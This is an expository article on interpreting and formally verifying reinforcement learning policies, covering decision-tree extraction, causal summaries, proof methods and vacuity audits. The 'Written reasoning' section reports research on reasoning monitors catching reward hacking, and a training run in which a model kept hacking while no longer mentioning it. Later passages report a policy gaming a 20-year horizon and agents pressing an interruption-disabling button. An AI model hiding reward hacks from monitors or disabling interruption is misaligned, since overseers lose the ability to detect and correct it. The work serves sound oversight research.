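Reinforcement learning trains a small neural network to choose actions from relations between objects, such as the distance between them, and another algorithm copies the network into a decision tree. In the game Skiing, for example, one tree steered right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

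The tree is stronger evidence than a decoded activation because the policy has no other route from the screen to the action. If the tree compares the heights of the two paddles on the way to a decision, the policy uses that comparison. Repairs are also simpler than in the maze network, since removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining eliminated the Pong shortcut. The SCoBots' readable policies did at least as well as the deep agents in all nine games tested.

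Another limitation is that the SCoBots received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory instead of finding the objects in the picture themselves. When Delfosse and colleagues hid 5 per cent of the objects and added errors of a few pixels to the positions, object-based agents with neural networks still learned well in every game except Kangaroo. The errors could be much worse in a setting less orderly than an Atari game.

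People also have to choose the concepts in advance. The list has no concept for the layout of a maze, which an agent needs in Ms. Pac-Man. When the researchers removed the relations and kept only the objects, the tree-based agents did worse in six of the nine games. If a policy needs a concept that nobody has thought of, the designers must either accept worse play or supply the missing information through a channel that people can't read.

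People can read a rule without being able to tell whether it is spurious. Delfosse and colleagues could recognise the comparison of the two paddles as a mistake because they knew how Pong works. In a task that people understand less well, an expert might delete a useful concept or keep a misleading one. The tree also explains only the agent it belongs to, so the researchers had to test the deep agents separately.

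### Summaries from perturbed actions

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make a finished policy more readable without rebuilding it. They run the policy many times and add a small random nudge $\delta A_t$ to each action before the agent carries it out. They then look for a simple model of how the nudges affect the total reward $Y$:

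$$Y = \alpha Z + \text{noise}, \qquad Z = \tau(\text{states, actions}).$$

The function $\tau$ reduces an episode to one number, $Z$, and $\alpha$ is the effect of $Z$ on the reward. The function $\omega$ converts the nudges in an episode into a shift in $Z$. Training adjusts the functions until nudges affect the simple model much as they affect the real episodes. Because the nudges are random, the method can separate what changes the reward from what only accompanies a high reward.

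The researchers keep $\tau$ easy to interpret by making it a sum of separate contributions, one for each variable at each time step. They can then plot, for example, which positions of a robot's joint at each time step are associated with success.

They tried the method on policies that had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The physics is the same in both directions, but the summary showed that one policy earned more reward when it swung clockwise than anticlockwise. For another policy, the summary indicated that more torque in the negative direction would help toward the end of an episode. The recordings confirmed this, as the policy sometimes let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then had to take it through a full turn to get it back up.

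They also studied a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. The arm did well when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as the ball arrived, and badly when it swung forward too early. According to the summary, balls toward the outer edge of the table and balls that bounced close to the net were also hard to return. This fitted a plot of 400 missed balls, where more passed above the racket and on its outer side than below it or on its inner side.

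These findings are useful for understanding when a policy fails, but they do not identify the cue it uses, as the Pong experiments aim to do. Kekić and colleagues perturb the actions and measure the reward, so they learn only what the reward depends on. Suppose one Pong agent follows the ball, another follows the opponent, and the opponent always stays level with the ball. Nudging the agents' paddles does not separate the ball from the opponent, so both agents produce the same episodes and receive the same summary. The method might do better with policy confounding, because a large enough nudge can push an agent off its usual path.

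The method also assumes that a single cause affects the reward linearly. It suits continuous actions such as torque, and would need adapting for choices such as "up" or "down". Someone must also supply meaningful variables. For the pendulum, the researchers supplied the angle instead of the coordinates that the policy received. Policies that work from images would need a further step to turn pixels into objects. The researchers prove that if a perfect summary exists, it is unique apart from its scale and zero point. The proof does not guarantee that one exists, and it covers systems in which noise and nudges simply add to each variable.

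### Written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to show directly what rule they are using. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that a second model that read the reasoning of o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, could be far better at catching reward hacking in programming tasks than one that saw only o3-mini's actions and outputs. This worked even when the second model was GPT-4o, which is weaker than o3-mini.

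But the policy also produces the reasoning, token by token, just as it produces its answers, and training can change both in the same way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

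If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent as these features, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to about 46. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the hacking got worse.

The penalty had the same flaw as the proxy rewards in earlier examples. Because it depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, a model can avoid it either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. In ordinary training, a mention of a shortcut is good evidence that the model took one, but that connection weakens once mentions are penalized.

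Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, because the quoted passage does not give the number of hacks in the second run, and hacking can increase during training without any such penalty. The result also comes from a single small run. *CoT Monitoring* found that including a monitor of the reasoning in the reward could improve agents as long as training did not optimise against it too strongly, so the harm may depend on the strength of that optimisation.

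A model's reasoning may be unreliable even if training doesn't penalize it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test for it did not yet exist. In Google's training run, the model's solutions revealed shortcuts that its reasoning had left out.

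## What formal verification of a policy shows

Formal verification checks a policy on a whole set of inputs at once, often an infinite one, whereas a behavioural test tries inputs one at a time. Verification ends in a mathematical proof or a counterexample. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts the methods by whether they concern a single decision or a whole run, and by whether they establish a certainty or a probability.

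### Single decisions

In step-wise verification, the tester states a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of forbidden outputs $\mathcal{Y}$. The policy network $f$ violates the property if

$$\exists\, x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

Suppose a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. $\mathcal{X}$ contains every sensor reading within the sensor's margin of error, and $\mathcal{Y}$ contains the outputs that would make the robot drive forward. If a program proves that no $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$ produces an output in $\mathcal{Y}$, the robot will not drive forward on any of those readings. The proof requires no model of the environment because it concerns only the network's response to one input at a time. For the same reason, it does not show whether the robot's turn will avoid the obstacle.

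One way to prove that a policy network satisfies a property is to write both as constraints and have a solver search for an input that violates the property. This problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the number of nonlinear units in the network. Another way is to compute ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. The resulting output range contains every possible output but may also contain impossible ones. If it excludes the forbidden outputs, the property holds. Otherwise, the program splits the input set into smaller pieces and tries again, which can also take exponentially many steps.

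Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, compared how long it took to verify two kinds of Pong policy. For each of five game states, they calculated how far the state could change before the policy chose a different action. For a decision tree, this took under three seconds per state. For a neural network, a solver took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

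A tester may also want to find all the inputs on which the policy fails, which is even harder to compute. On one aircraft benchmark that Marzari and colleagues report, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. A sampling method found 90.5 per cent of the failing region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent.

### A proof that passes a shortcut

Take a Pong policy that receives two numbers, the ball's height $b$ and the opponent's height $e$. Both are measured from the agent's own paddle and run from −1 to 1. The policy moves up when

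$$0.1b + 0.9e > 0$$

and down otherwise, so it mostly follows the opponent, as the trained agents seemed to do. The designers want it to move up whenever the ball is clearly above the paddle, with $b$ between 0.2 and 1.

If the tester takes the input set from ordinary games, $e$ is always within 0.1 of $b$. Then

$$0.1b + 0.9e \;\geq\; 0.1b + 0.9(b - 0.1) \;=\; b - 0.09 \;\geq\; 0.11.$$

The score is positive throughout, which proves that the policy always moves up. If $e$ can instead take any value from −1 to 1, the inputs include $b = 0.2$ and $e = -1$, where the score is $0.02 - 0.9 = -0.88$ and the policy moves down, away from the ball. The policy and the property are the same in both cases, so whether the verifier finds the shortcut depends only on the input set.

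The table gives the lowest score that each of four policies can reach while the ball is between 0.2 and 1.

| Score | Opponent within 0.1 of the ball | Opponent anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1b + 0.9e$ | 0.11 | −0.88 |
| $0.5b + 0.5e$ | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| $0.9b + 0.1e$ | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| $b$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All four policies pass on the narrow set, but only the last two pass on the wide one. The third policy still gives the opponent some weight. With the ball at 0.05 and the opponent at −1, the policy's score is −0.055, so the opponent can decide the policy's move when the ball is nearly level with the paddle. The proof on the wide set shows only that the opponent cannot change the move while the ball is at 0.2 or higher.

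Testers often verify a policy over a small neighbourhood around a recorded state, to allow for sensor noise. This would not reveal that the first policy follows the wrong object. If the ball and the opponent are both at 0.5 and each reading can be off by 0.1, the score is still at least 0.4, so the policy could be certified as robust to noise.

A map of the failures would be more informative. On the wide set, the first policy fails whenever $e \leq -b/9$, which is about 47 per cent of the set. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) takes a related approach for games with discrete states. Its exact search finds the connected region around a state in which the policy's action stays the same, and the smallest changes that alter the action. The same idea can be applied to the first policy with both objects at 0.2. Lowering the ball to −1 leaves the score at 0.08, so the policy still moves up,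 but lowering the opponent to −0.03 makes it move down. This shows that the policy follows the opponent, and the test doesn't require specifying the correct action.

*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) also avoids specifying the correct action. It proposes training several networks independently, then using verification to find a subset that agree strongly on every input in a domain. The assumption is that independent networks will usually agree only where they are right. The method should help with faults that vary with the random seed, such as the choice of colour channel in the maze experiments. It would not help if all the networks learned the same shortcut, because they would then agree on the wrong action.

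### Whole runs

Multi-step verification means trying to prove that no run from a given set of starting states reaches a bad state. This requires a model of the environment, or a conservative approximation of one, because each action affects what the policy sees next. The amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the run. Approximation errors also accumulate from step to step, and can make the calculated set of reachable states so much larger than the true set that the proof fails.

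Bastani and colleagues produced a proof of this kind for a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. They trained a neural network and extracted a 31-node decision tree from it. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. After the researchers added one rule to the tree, they proved that it never loses. The game has no time limit, so they proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, and the same argument then applies from each new position. Each check took about five seconds.

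They could not do the same for Atari Pong because they had no model of how the game behaves. The toy game has no opponent, so its proof has no bearing on the shortcut. Even a full proof for Atari Pong might not expose the shortcut. If the model included only the built-in opponent, the ball and the opponent would stay close together in every run, and a policy that followed the opponent could pass. In multi-step verification, the model of the environment limits what the proof covers, as the input set did in the linear example.

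Correct single decisions do not guarantee a safe run. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied networks that advise an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Earlier work had mostly verified single decisions, such as whether the system orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran instead worked backwards from near-collisions to find the starting positions that lead to them. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

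The program usually found a failure within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. Random simulation rarely finds such failures. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 failures on average. When the vertical gap between them was closing, most batches contained none.

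Bak and Tran proved the system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid before the networks receive them, so it does not strictly cover the original system.

### Proofs about probabilities

Many environments involve chance, so a policy that never fails may be impossible. Probabilistic verification then calculates or bounds the probability of failure. For a single decision, it bounds the probability of a forbidden action when the input is uncertain. For whole runs, it requires the probabilities with which the environment moves from state to state. Some methods estimate the probability of failure from sampled runs and give a confidence level, while others calculate it exactly from the model.

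A tool called COOL-MC calculates the exact probability of any outcome under a given policy. It begins at the initial state, queries the policy for its action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state. Once the policy's actions are fixed, the only uncertainty left is chance in the environment, so a standard program can compute the probabilities. The results are exact for the model of the environment, though the probabilities in that model may be wrong.

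*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied the tool to a benchmark built from the records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the trained policy, the probability that a patient survives was 0.8751, the highest that any policy can achieve in this model. Under the worst possible policy, it would be 0.633.

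Gross then examined which of the 47 inputs the policy relied on. In 93.4 per cent of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Removing that input also reduced survival more than removing any other. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, much like the drone that repeated its last command. Such a policy could fail where past doses no longer correlate with the patient's condition.

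This is good evidence that the policy relies on the previous dose, but weaker evidence that the reliance is spurious. Shuffling one input between states creates patients unlike any in the model. The previous dose may also help the network tell the model's 716 clinical states apart. Within the model, this reliance causes no extra deaths, so whether it is a fault depends entirely on its effect on patients the model does not cover.

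*COOL-MC* (2026) verifies a bridge maintenance policy with and without a change to one of its inputs, the year. The policy decides each year how much to spend on three bridges over 20 years, and the probability that a bridge fails is 3.55 per cent. When the input was altered so that the policy always acted as if it were in the last four years, the probability rose to 7.54 per cent. This is the same kind of intervention as swapping a cue in a gridworld, except that the calculation covers every possible run of the model instead of a sample.

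The study treats this as reward hacking, because the policy is not penalized if a bridge collapses after year 20. In the model, an unmaintained bridge loses at most one of its ten condition levels a year, so a sound bridge cannot fail in the last few years however little maintenance it gets. Verification can miss the same failures as the reward if both use the same model. Here the verified model also stops at year 20, so the original figure of 3.55 per cent could not have revealed the problem.

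### Rules that never come into play

A policy can also satisfy a requirement because the situation the requirement covers never arises, which is called vacuous satisfaction. In the linear example, the requirement "if the ball is high and the opponent is low, move up" holds on the narrow input set because no input in that set has a high ball and a low opponent.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, studies this in FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani's version adds an activation square and a reset square. The specification is

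$$\mathsf{F}\,\text{goal} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{hole} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,(\text{act} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{reset}),$$

where $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some point" and $\mathsf{G}$ means "always". The agent must reach the goal, never enter a hole, and visit the reset square at some point after any visit to the activation square.

Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses the activation square and later the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, but only the first relies on the reset that the last clause allows. To distinguish them, Bacchiani supposes that resetting is impossible. The last clause then means "never visit the activation square", and only the second path satisfies this stricter formula.

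The vacuity score extends this test to a policy. For a clause $\psi$ in a formula $\varphi$, it is

$$V_\psi(\pi) = 1 - P(\text{the run fails the stricter formula} \mid \text{the run satisfies } \varphi).$$

If 30 per cent of a policy's successful runs cross the activation square and then reset, its score is 0.7. A score of 1 means the clause never made a difference to a successful run. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the formula.

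Bacchiani's audit first checks whether the policy satisfies the formula, then measures whether the clause mattered in the successful runs, and finally looks for the reason. For the last step, it helps to know the lowest vacuity score any satisfying policy could have. In FrozenLake this score is 0, so the environment does not force agents to avoid the activation square.

Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, a reward only for satisfying the formula, and a shaped reward that also gives credit for progress towards satisfying it. Each group was compared with other agents that did about equally well on both the task and the formula. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula were the most likely to leave one of its clauses unused, with vacuity scores averaging 0.24 higher than those of their comparison agents (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 0.33).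 Agents with the shaped reward had scores 0.17 lower than their comparison agents (0.06 to 0.27). The ordinary reward made no clear difference.

The audit gave different explanations in other tasks.

| Task | Requirement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | After a maintenance warning, visit the maintenance location | All agents avoided the warning, so the requirement never applied |
| Water Tank | After switching a valve, leave it in its new position for a while | Agents had to switch the valve, so the requirement did apply |
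| OfficeWorld | Deliver coffee and mail, collected in either order | All agents succeeded, and the reward did not explain which order they used |
| Safe Interruptibility | Never press the button that disables interruption | 47 of 50 agents trained on the task reward pressed it, but none trained on the formula did |
| A 9-by-9 grid | Visit coloured squares in order and avoid hazards | All 28 agents with the shaped reward learned to do this, and none did with either other reward |

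Formal verification would confirm that the Taxi agents always respond to a maintenance warning, although nobody knows what they would do after one. The study's main weakness is its scale. All the tasks are small enough to solve exactly, and FrozenLake was the only one where equally successful agents trained on different rewards differed in vacuity.

### Why removing a clause may reveal nothing

To find out whether a clause influenced training, a researcher might weaken it, retrain the agent and compare the two policies. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can be uninformative. Let $\varphi_{\text{weak}}$ be a weaker version of $\varphi_{\text{strong}}$, so that every run satisfying the strong formula also satisfies the weak one. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a run that satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and that some policy $\pi$ always satisfies the strong formula. Then

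$$1 = P_\pi(\varphi_{\text{strong}}) \leq P_\pi(\varphi_{\text{weak}}) \leq 1,$$

which makes $\pi$ optimal for both. If Bacchiani's reset clause were dropped, for instance, both eight-move paths would still earn full reward. An agent that avoided the activation square before could do so again. If it took the other path instead, it might only have settled a tie differently.

The same holds for the shaped reward, because the extra rewards do not change which policies are optimal. Yet in FrozenLake, the shaped and plain rewards led to clearly different vacuity scores over 50 agents each. A change to the reward can therefore affect which of several optimal policies agents find, and enough training runs can reveal this. The theorem is a good reason to distrust comparisons between two single agents, but not comparisons between large groups.

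Bacchiani also examined 173 published specifications, which contain 4,526 places where someone could weaken part of a formula. Only 631 of these, or 14 per cent, passed some basic checks. Many of the rest failed because weakening one part gave the same formula as weakening another, so retraining could not have separated their effects. Bacchiani checked only the formulas and trained no agents on them.

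As a positive control, Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit FrozenLake's activation square on their way to the goal and 50 to avoid it. All 100 learned what their own formula required, and the two groups' movements differed far more than chance would explain. This confirms that the method can detect an influence when there is one, although the test was easy because the two requirements were opposites.

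### Looking inside verified runs

Researchers can also use verification to choose the states on which to study a network's activations. Gross and Spieker (2025) did this in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* for a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. They proved that the taxi completes two jobs with probability 1 and collected the 206 states involved in the proof. They then measured the correlation between each pair of neurons' activations over those states, and ranked the neurons by their links to other well-connected neurons.

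The passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs ranked highest among the inputs. When the researchers disconnected these inputs and ran the verification again, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25. There are four possible destinations after the first job, so the taxi could apparently no longer identify the right one.

The second verification, not the correlations, shows that the policy needs these inputs. Gross and Spieker do not report the effect of disconnecting low-ranked inputs, so it is less clear how well the ranking separates the inputs that matter from the rest. Disconnecting an input can also produce unfamiliar inputs, which is the same drawback as hiding the opponent in Pong.

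### Whether a proof makes reasons irrelevant

One can argue that once a policy's behaviour is certain, the reasons for it stop mattering. If a proof covers every input the policy will receive, and the proven property describes everything the designers want, the policy will do the right thing every time, even if it relies on an odd cue. Nobody needs to know why the repaired decision tree in toy Pong has its particular thresholds, because an explanation would be less certain than the proof and would not change any prediction about the game.

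The opposing argument is that nobody can list all the relevant inputs. Designers who knew that the opponent might stop tracking the ball could include that case in the verification, but they could also have included it in training. The sepsis model has a more ordinary version of this problem, because its records date from 2001 to 2012 and doctors may since have changed how they give fluids. The proof of optimal survival does not apply to patients treated differently, and for them it matters a great deal whether the policy responds to the patient or to the last dose.

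When the inputs are few and have known limits, the tester can let each input take any value in its range, without guessing which correlation might break. This catches the shortcut in the linear example. It may also produce counterexamples that could never occur, but a person can rule those out.

The reply is much weaker for a policy that works from images. Most combinations of pixels are not Pong screens, and it is hard to define the set of all screens on which the ball is above the paddle. Bastani and colleagues note that most verification tasks need a model of the environment described by quantities such as positions and speeds. Policies with memory are also harder to verify because their actions depend on past observations as well as the current one. According to Marzari and colleagues, transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are also hard to verify with existing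 methods, partly because many verifiers are designed for networks built from linear pieces.

The first view therefore seems right for small systems with a trustworthy model, and the second for most agents that people now train. Even then, the reasons for a policy's behaviour matter mainly as a clue to how it will behave outside the proven set. Designers can also use them to extend the proof. For example, if an audit finds that a FrozenLake agent always avoids the activation square, the designers can start the agent on that square and verify that it still goes on to reset.
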